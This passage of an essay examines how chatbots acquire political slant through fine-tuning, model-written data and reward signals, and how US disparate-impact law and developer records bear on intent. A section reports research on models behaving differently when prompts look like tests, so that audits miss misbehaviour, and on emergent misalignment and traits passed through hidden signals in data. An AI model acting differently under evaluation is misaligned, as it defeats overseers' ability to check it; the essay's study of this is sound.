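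The effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance to teach a class. They suggest that the model learns from the intent the assistant seems to have in the examples, as well as from their content. This makes side effects harder to find by inspection, since an investigator could read the code in both datasets and see no difference.

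The same thing can happen with politics, even when the training data is respectable. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers in dry academic prose that favoured either free markets or intervention. None of the answers mentioned a party or a politician. The free-market version moved to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and the interventionist version moved to the left. Models trained to favour country music, or pop and hip-hop, shifted similarly.

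Some of their datasets resembled what a business might use. One consisted of 50 questions about hiring, performance reviews and conflicts at work, with answers in the style of a human resources consultant who stresses structural causes and the affected employee's perspective. Training on it shifted answers on unrelated subjects to the left, by about 90% as much as training on the interventionist economics answers did. A company that wanted a helpful workplace assistant could end up with one that leans politically, without anyone having thought about politics beyond the workplace.

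GPT-4.1 shifted to the political right after training on economics answers written to be balanced. An outsider who noticed the shift might suspect that a conservative at the company had caused it, even though the staff had asked for balance.

Some of the effects were small. On an outside set of opinion questions, the model's partisan score moved from 0.05 to 0.01 after the free-market training and to 0.07 after the interventionist training. The shifts were also smaller in Google's Gemma 3, and mixing in ordinary assistant data weakened them. Graham and colleagues graded the answers mainly with GPT-4.1, but the same pattern appeared with graders from other companies and on a multiple-choice test that needed no grader.

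A model's political lean can also move in a direction that makes no obvious political sense. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to name sports teams from coastal states as its favourites and another to name Southern teams. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative, but both changed in similar ways, becoming more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. Both also became less coherent, so some of the change may be noise. Conversely, *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' scores on that test, but that the political content of the data made no difference.

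These results bear on what a developer foresaw, which courts treat as evidence of intent. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, experts surveyed before the results were known failed to predict emergent misalignment. A developer that produced a similar side effect at the time could plausibly say that it did not foresee it. That excuse is getting weaker because Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the strength of a trained behaviour in its own domain predicts how far it spreads to others, and that much the same relationship holds for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes.

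Graham and colleagues also describe a way to preview the effects of training that takes little compute. They put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt and asked it about other subjects. Its answers usually shifted in the same direction as they did after full training, though not as far, and the preview missed some shifts altogether. A developer that ran such a preview, saw a political shift and trained the model anyway would have foreseen the slant, and its files would show that.

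### Traits passed on through other models' data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and this text can pass on a lean even if it has nothing to do with politics. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and trained a "student" model on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The effect, called subliminal learning, appeared only when the teacher and the student had the same base model or closely matched ones.

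Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They found that the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the model's weights, and largely vanished when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. One student model named wolves 50% of the time with the matching prompt and 13% with no system prompt.

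*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected part of this account. In one experiment, student models were trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored cats. A fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, while one trained with the smallest LoRA adapter did so 87% of the time. Other common ways of restraining how much a model changes also strengthened the effect, so it isn't peculiar to LoRA. More training data strengthened it too.

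Most of these traits are simple, and Nature Asia notes that whether more complex ones spread in the same way needs further research. A consistent view of health care is much more complex than a preference for owls. But if political leans can spread this way, an investigator could read every line of the training set that produced a lean and find no political content. The investigator would need to know which model wrote the data and what the developer had done to that model. Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may have to examine the origins of models and data as well as behaviour.

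### Answers that change with the user or the test

An audit covers only the answers a model gives the auditor. Those answers can change with the user's apparent politics, as Grok 3's did on abortion, or with the user's language. When Bladon and Bent asked the French company Mistral's chat model about international disputes in English, it tended to side against France, with a score of −1.46. In French its score was +0.45. The English figure is shaky because the model seldom answered in the required form, but an audit in one language would have missed the difference.

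A model may also behave differently when a request looks like a test. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments in which generic tests failed to detect misbehaviour that still appeared when prompts resembled the training examples. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes two reasons for such differences, which look the same during the test. The model may have learned habits that happen to fit the style of test questions, or its behaviour may depend on recognising the test in a way that serves some other objective.

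A good score on a political test is therefore weaker evidence of neutrality than it seems, particularly if the developer trained the model on similar questions. But a model can be balanced in tests and slanted in ordinary use even if the developer didn't mean to fool anyone. The developer may have trained it on examples that looked like tests, and the training may not have carried over to the way people usually write.

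### How a company's records can trace a habit

OpenAI has given an unusually detailed account of how a company can use its own records to find the source of unintended behaviour. In 2025 its models began to mention goblins and gremlins, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. Outsiders could notice this but could not find out why it had happened.

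The company's usage records first linked the goblin mentions to the "Nerdy" personality, an option users could choose. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins. Its system prompt contained an instruction to be playful but none to mention goblins. Staff then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with goblins higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, perhaps because the company had reused some of the model's outputs as training examples.

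This is a fairly convincing explanation of an emergent habit. Somebody chose to reward playfulness, and the records show how that choice led to goblins. A left lean could come in the same way from a reward for empathy or thoroughness, and a similar search might reveal it.

The timeline also shows how outputs can mislead. OpenAI knew about the habit by November 2025, yet GPT-5.5, released months later, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. If the habit had been political, the increase would have looked like approval. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Dated training logs could confirm this, though a company has much less reason to hide the truth about a habit like this one than about a political slant.

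### Which records bear on intent

An investigator of political slant would want to see five kinds of record. The table matches them with the kinds of evidence in Arlington Heights and with what federal agencies can request under memo M-26-04.

| Record | Related evidence in Arlington Heights | Does M-26-04 list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification of how the model should behave | Statements by decision makers, and the company's usual priorities | Not by name |
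| Instructions to raters | Statements by decision makers | Not by name |
| Decisions about the mix of training data | Departures from usual priorities | Partly, as training activities that affect accuracy |
| History of the system prompt | Sequence of events | Current prompts, but not past versions |
| Internal bias tests and the company's responses | Impact, history and usual procedure | Results and methods, but not responses |

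Instructions to raters may be the most revealing records, because they turn a general aim into choices between particular answers. "Prefer the more detailed answer" is ambiguous by itself, as the two managers show, but the worked examples that accompany it may be less so. If the examples always mark the Democratic answer as the more detailed one, somebody either chose them for that reason or failed to notice the pattern. Earlier drafts could help to settle which, for instance if they show that a manager removed examples that marked the Republican answer as more detailed.

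A log of decisions about training data should record what the company left out, why, and what alternatives it considered. Suppose staff compared three filters and chose one that removed many conservative sites, even though it scored worse than the others on every quality measure the company normally uses. That choice would depart from the company's usual priorities, like approving flats where the village's own policy ruled them out. The log should also list any model that wrote training examples, since the slant may have come from that model.

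System prompts are easier to study because they are short and software can record each change, its date, and who made and approved it. With these records, an investigator could see whether a new line followed an executive's complaint, and could run the model with the old and new prompts to measure the line's effect. A complete history would have made xAI's account of its unauthorised changes much easier to check.

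Test results show what the company knew, provided the record includes who saw them and when. The company's response to the results is more informative still, and an experiment by Bohren and colleagues shows why. They asked people acting as employers to offer wages to workers based on short profiles. The employers offered Americans less than Indians, wrongly believing that Americans did much worse at the task. The two groups did equally well, and a researcher who assumed that the employers knew this would have concluded that they disliked Americans. When the team told them how each group had performed, the employers changed their offers to later workers in the direction that corrected the mistake.

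The economists reasoned that people who are merely mistaken will change their behaviour when they get accurate information, while people who use a false belief to cover hostility probably won't. An internal bias test gives a developer similar information. If the developer then tries to remove the slant, that suggests the slant was unwanted. But the comparison is imperfect, because the employers could change an offer at will, whereas retraining a model may fail. A developer may also remove an intended slant because it fears exposure. Messages and test logs from the weeks after the result would help to establish whether a developer whose model stayed slanted had tried to fix it, and whether one that did fix it was reluctant to.

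### What federal agencies can ask to see

The minimum information that Vought requires agencies to request would rarely show intent. For example, a developer might report in its model summary that the model leans left on a political test, without explaining how the lean came about.

Agencies that want more information can request items from a longer list. It includes actions during pretraining and post-training that affect the accuracy of answers, and system prompts, especially instructions for handling questions open to interpretation. It also includes the kinds of output that safety filters block, and the methods and results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts. Agencies can also ask what a reseller changed.

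Two other items on the list could help determine intent. Agencies can ask about training done outside the United States and about any changes made to comply with the rules of a government other than the federal one. A Chinese developer that answered fully would have to mention its duty to uphold socialist values. An American developer might have to disclose changes it made because of a state law on discrimination. Either answer would reveal why the developer made a change, which most items on the list do not cover.

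The list does not mention instructions to raters or records of internal decisions. But Vought presents it as examples and says that requests should concern actions directly relevant to the two principles. An agency could reasonably argue that telling raters which political answers to prefer is such an action. He also suggests that agencies consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds features to a model under contract. Over time, those disclosures would record part of the history that a single snapshot lacks.

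Vought tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requirements that force vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. The weights would be of limited use for determining intent. With them, an agency could run unlimited tests without the vendor's filters and examine the model's internal activity. It might find out how the model produces a lean, but it could not use the weights to tell the two companies apart, because their models would have identical weights. A page of rater instructions, or the email that explained them, would be better evidence of why the lean was there.

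### What published specifications can prove

Some developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's statements of character. These are the easiest records to get, and they show what a company says its aims are. An instruction in them to favour one party would be close to an admission of intent, since a company without that aim would be unlikely to publish it.

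A promise of neutrality is much weaker evidence. Nearly every developer would make it, including one that secretly wanted a slant, so by Bayes' rule it should barely change an investigator's mind. It is more useful as a baseline for judging the model's answers.

Even a long specification also can't anticipate every political question, so the people who design rewards and guide raters have to fill the gaps. The Nerdy prompt contained no request for goblins, and a reader would not have predicted them from it. Models also don't always behave as their makers say they should, as the left-leaning answers from Grok and Arya show.

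To find out whether a company followed its specification, an investigator needs the version in force during training and the internal documents used to apply it. Suppose the company promises equally strong arguments for both parties in its public specification but instructs raters to mark down conservative sources. The conflict might be an oversight if different teams wrote the specification and the rater instructions and never compared them, but that is hard to believe if the same manager approved both in the same week.

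## What can be asked of a developer when intent cannot be shown?

The Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power without finding that it meant to discriminate. The Court asked whether the company's diploma requirement shut out Black workers and whether the company needed the requirement. An investigator who cannot get a developer's records can ask similar questions about a chatbot. American courts would rarely act on the answers, because the main laws on disparate impact do not cover political opinion. But an agency choosing a model, or a developer reviewing its own, could use them to decide whether to accept a slant that perhaps nobody chose.

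### The three steps of an impact case

Congress wrote the disparate impact test into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch, sets out the test's three steps. The right-hand column of the table adapts them to political slant.

| Step | In an employment case | For a chatbot |
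|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The worker shows that a particular practice causes unequal results | The investigator shows that a particular training choice causes the lean |
| Justification | The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The developer shows that the choice makes the model more accurate or safer |
| Alternative | The worker shows that the employer refused an equally effective practice with less unequal results | The investigator shows that the developer refused an equally capable model with less lean |

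The worker has to name a practice because of Wards Cove v. Atonio, a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery. Most of the cannery workers were not white, while most of the company's other workers were. The Supreme Court held that this comparison was not enough. Unequal numbers can have many innocent causes, and an employer that had to justify every imbalance might adopt racial quotas to avoid being sued.

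A finding that a chatbot leans left is much like the raw comparison at the cannery, because it doesn't identify the practice responsible. In the hypothetical audit where the left's share of better answers rose from 52% to 59% during preference training, the investigator knows at which stage the shift occurred but not which practice caused it. If a model is closed, only its developer can repeat the training without a particular guideline, so a strict requirement to prove which practice caused the lean would defeat most outside complaints. A buyer could reasonably ask the developer to run that experiment once an audit has established the lean.

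The developer's justification has to fit the lean the audit found. A filter against medical misinformation might explain one-sided answers about vaccines, but not a weaker defence of Republican tax policy. The developer should also show that the filter works. Like Duke Power's diploma requirement, the filter would be hard to defend if the model made no more medical errors without it.

### Searching for a less slanted model

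A good justification is not enough if the developer could have got the same benefit with less slant. Black, Koepke and Kim (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model "almost always exists". This is because of model multiplicity, which means that many different models can make equally few mistakes, but about different people. Two lending models might each be right about 85% of borrowers, yet one might approve many more women. They think it makes little sense to call a model necessary if the company could have found a fairer one with reasonable effort.

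Computer scientists have tried several ways to search for less discriminatory models. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes an optimisation method from Gillis, Meursault and Ustun. It limits how many false positives and false negatives a model may produce on a fixed dataset, then uses a solver to look for a model with less disparity. The method works for linear models, which add up weighted factors. A language model is far too complex for this kind of search because it has billions of weights and most requests have no single right answer.

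Laufer and colleagues tested a cruder method that would be easier to copy. They retrained a model up to 100 times on random resamples of the same data, kept the version with the smallest disparity on a separate set, and checked it on data they had not yet used. On average, training more versions reduced the disparity of the one they kept, with no loss of performance in this test. A chatbot developer could repeat preference training 20 times with different random seeds and release the least slanted of the equally capable results. That would help only if the slant varied from run to run. If the ratings favour one side, every run will probably slant the same way, and the developer will have to change the ratings or the instructions to raters.

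Companies often reply that fairness reduces accuracy. Laufer and colleagues worked out when that must be true. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 500 from each of two groups, and 300 in the first group and 200 in the second would repay. A lender who knew who would repay would approve 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. To equalise the rates with the fewest errors, the lender could turn away 100 good borrowers from the first group, and would then be right about 900 of the 1,000 applicants. So if a lender's model is right about 85% of applicants, some rule with equal approval rates is at least as accurate. But the calculation uses knowledge that no real lender has, so the rule may be impossible to find in practice.

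A search can also seem to succeed when it hasn't. With no limit on complexity, one can build a rule that scores perfectly on old applicants and shows no disparity among recent ones by memorising the old answers and approving everyone recent. Similarly, a chatbot that had memorised an auditor's 400 pairs would look balanced on those pairs but might still be slanted on other prompts. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative by the performance one can reasonably expect from it on new cases. For slant, that means testing it on prompts that nobody used in the search.

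Finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. But Laufer and colleagues prove that a company with full information could efficiently get as close to the best model as it liked, so the difficulty of finding the best one is a weak excuse for not looking. A developer has a better excuse when two models looked equally fair before release and only real use showed which was fairer. An investigator should judge fault by what the developer could have known at release, but the later evidence also counts in deciding which model the developer should offer next.

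The parties may still disagree about what "equally capable" means. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* describes such a dispute at Upstart, which uses AI to assess borrowers. An independent monitor found that Upstart's model did not use proxies for race but approved Black applicants at lower rates, and proposed changes that would narrow the gap. Upstart refused because the changes would make the model less accurate at predicting defaults and early repayment. The monitor thought the loss was "so small as to not be meaningful". Chatbot developers would have the same dispute over a half-point loss on a coding benchmark. One sensible threshold for a meaningful loss is the variation between two training runs with the same recipe, since developers already accept differences of that size as chance.

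### Consistency training as an alternative

The consistency training that Phan and colleagues published in May 2026 is a plausible candidate for a less slanted alternative. They wrote two sets of 500 prompts on about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. The questions in one set are about how good or bad a particular left-wing or right-wing position is, and a grading model rewards direct, substantial answers whichever side the prompt favours.

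The other set asks the model to tell the user about a topic. For each topic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one answer with a hidden left-wing spin and one with a hidden right-wing spin. The grader, also Gemini, placed each new answer between those two examples on a five-point scale and gave the highest reward at the midpoint. It also scored the answer's helpfulness. The training multiplied the two rewards, so an evasive answer received little reward even if its tone was balanced.

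| Measure | Qwen3-14B before | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent framing of matched topics | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness on matched topics | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's test | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals on Anthropic's test | 4% | 0% |

Anthropic's prompts differ considerably from the training prompts, so the model had not just learned a format. Its own policy preferences also moved, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale that put Joe Biden at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5, but stayed well on the Democratic side.

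A system prompt would have taken less effort, but it worked less well and mostly replaced one fault with another. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, its framing score rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

Retraining Qwen took little data and no human labels, but its effect on the model's other abilities is less certain. A helpfulness score on political requests doesn't measure whether the model still writes code or solves equations as well as before, and an impact test would require evidence that it does. A developer could find out by running its usual benchmarks on both versions. The size of the improvement also depends on the grader. With a DeepSeek model as judge, the framing score after training was 45.2%, though the trained model still outperformed every rival on the combined measure.

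The two spun examples are a bigger worry because they define the middle. If Gemini wrote a mild left-wing answer and an extreme right-wing one, the midpoint would be right of centre, and training would push the model towards it. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and audited several models before choosing Gemini to write the examples, but somebody still had to decide that its examples were fair.

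### Is a correction a slant of its own?

If nobody chose a model's original lean, the engineer who removes it may be the first person to make a deliberate political decision about the model. Employers have faced the same objection. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than the others, because it feared a disparate impact suit. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court held that doing so was itself disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have lost such a suit.

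The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral-looking change intentional discrimination if it is meant to alter the racial balance. Applied to politics, that reasoning would make any retraining to reduce a left lean an intended slant to the right. A developer could then comply with a demand for neutral tools, such as the one in Trump's order on "woke AI", only if its model already happened to be neutral.

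The Harvard Law Review chapter *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* argues for reading Ricci narrowly. In one of its examples, the federal government sued Meta in 2022 because Meta's software showed housing adverts for mostly white areas disproportionately to white users. Meta agreed to add a second algorithm that rebalances who sees the adverts. A broad reading of Ricci would cast doubt on that kind of remedy and protect a biased system just because its formula looks neutral.

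The FTC's theory of deceptive steering could also apply to a correction for political slant, if the developer hid it and users did not expect it. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law complains that the proposal gives no clear standard for what counts as an "unexpected objective". People who ask for the case for either party's policy presumably expect equal help, so a developer that discloses its effort to provide it should be fairly safe, though one that secretly set a quota of conservative conclusions would not be.

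The best answer to the objection is to distinguish a fair procedure from a chosen result. The majority in Ricci accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair chance. New Haven went wrong by discarding the results after seeing who had passed, so particular firefighters lost the promotions they had competed for. Retraining a chatbot takes much less away from anyone, because people don't compete for a longer defence of a health care policy as they do for a promotion.

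Suppose a developer sets a procedure by telling its raters to reward equally detailed defences of any party's policy. The instruction applies in both directions, and the developer would keep it even if the left still won 53% of the pairs. Another developer sets a target by ordering its staff to retrain the model until the right wins half of the pairs. The staff could meet that target by making the answers for the left worse, which would help nobody. Consistency training combines a procedure with a target, since it rewards a good answer to either side's request on half of its prompts and rewards landing on a midpoint on the other half.

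Even with this distinction, correcting a model involves political judgment, because someone has to decide that gun control deserves matched essays and the claim that vaccines cause autism does not. But slant is a departure from a stated baseline, so a developer that deliberately moves its model towards a baseline it announced beforehand is trying to remove slant. A developer that aims past the baseline intends a slant, even if the model never passes it.

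The Supreme Court may soon decide how much a discriminatory aim matters when the targeted group still fares better than others. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports on a suit by parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, who say the district designed its race-neutral admissions rules for four selective schools to admit fewer Asian American children. The lower courts dismissed the case because those children were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. The parents reply that a district could then "set specific racial targets, hit them" and avoid any inquiry into its motives. An AI company could similarly push a left-leaning model to the right for partisan reasons, stop just short of neutral, and cite the remaining left lean as proof that it had neither harmed nor favoured conservatives.

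### Measuring a lean and leaving it alone

A company can know about a slant without intending it, as Feeney's case established, but knowing weakens its excuses. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* gives the example of a CV-screening tool that Amazon built and, in 2015, found was marking down women. If Amazon had used the tool anyway, it would have struggled to claim that it had no alternative, because it could have adjusted the tool.

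A developer's refusal to adjust a model is stronger evidence of intent when the adjustment would have few drawbacks. The Office of Legal Counsel, which is generally sceptical of impact claims, accepts that rejecting an equally effective alternative with no drawbacks supports a strong inference of intent. That inference doesn't follow if the alternative costs more or works less well, because either drawback is enough to explain the refusal.

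Suppose, for illustration, that an investigator puts the chance that a lean was intended at 20%, and expects a developer that wanted the lean to refuse any correction 90% of the time. If a developer that did not want the lean would still refuse a correction with serious drawbacks 70% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of intent only to 24%. If that developer would refuse a correction with no drawbacks just 20% of the time, a refusal raises the chance to 53%. Methods with few drawbacks, such as consistency training, therefore make inaction more suspicious than it used to be, provided they preserve the model's other abilities.

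A rule that treated every known lean as intended would be a bad idea, because a company could escape it by never testing. The Office of Legal Counsel points out that an employer often cannot know whether its hiring process has an unequal effect until it studies it. A chatbot developer is in the same position, and under such a rule a cautious lawyer might advise it not to test.

Dropping liability for unintended effects can discourage testing too. *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) cites labour economists who said fewer new clients had asked for broad audits of their employment practices in recent years. Some employers may be responding to the government's change of policy, and ending audits also saves money. Dubravka Tosic, who analyses data for discrimination cases, advised companies to keep collecting it.

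A developer has the strongest reason to test its model for political slant if it is responsible for any slant whether or not it tested. Massachusetts took roughly this approach with Earnest Operations, a student lender that paid $2.5 million in a 2025 settlement. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights notes that the state faulted the company for failing to test its models as well as for the alleged disparities. The GSA's reasonable-efforts requirement could give chatbot developers a similar reason to test, as long as agencies are more lenient with developers who find a slant and fail to correct it than with those who never test.

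### Disparate impact law in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped using the test. Executive Order 14281, which Trump signed in April 2025, rejected disparate impact liability on the ground that it creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes (as quoted by the Justice Department). In December 2025 the department removed the test from its own rules for recipients of federal funds. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII.

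Other agencies also moved away from disparate impact over the same summer. The Transportation Department withdrew part of its civil rights rules in June, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department will now treat a school policy that falls harder on one group as discrimination only if the harm is intentional. By August the FTC had joined them, arguing that disparate impact cases exceed its authority and in effect make companies decide by race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a plan to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the 1978 guidelines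 that contain the four-fifths rule.

The Office of Legal Counsel did not call the statute itself invalid, but it read each step of the impact test in the employer's favour. Under its reading, a practice need only be a rational way to serve a valid purpose, and an alternative fails if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, so Upstart would probably win its dispute. The opinion even lists high school graduation requirements among the practices that courts should presume to be job related, although Duke Power lost its case over such a requirement. It explains that loss by pointing to signs of hidden intent, namely that the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a written test on the day Title VII took effect. On this reading, the impact test is only a way to detect hidden intent.

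Supporters of the opinion say the older reading pushed employers towards quotas. The Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group quoted by Bloomberg Government, thinks it clears the way for "a true meritocracy". *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Husch Blackwell, summarises a rebuttal that former EEOC leaders published on 1 July. They argue that Title VII has always covered practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the motive, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in Ricci that no other justice joined. They also call the impact test one of the few legal safeguards against untested AI hiring tools. The Workday case supports this last point. The judge dismissed Derek Mobley's intentional discrimination claim for lack of evidence of intent, so his challenge to the software would have ended without the impact claims.

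The opinion does not bind courts. Workers can still sue under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws. The Montgomery County case is about the Constitution and school admissions, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that it could also affect employment law.

Even if the government's view prevailed completely, it would not settle what to ask of chatbot developers. Its main argument is that the Constitution forbids the government to push employers into decisions based on race. The Office of Legal Counsel itself says that disparate-impact claims about age do not raise the same problems, because courts do not treat age as a suspect category like race. A developer that makes its chatbot's answers on tax policy more even-handed also does not classify anyone by race. The constitutional risk in that case comes from the First Amendment, and it arises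 when the government, rather than a customer or the company itself, demands the change.
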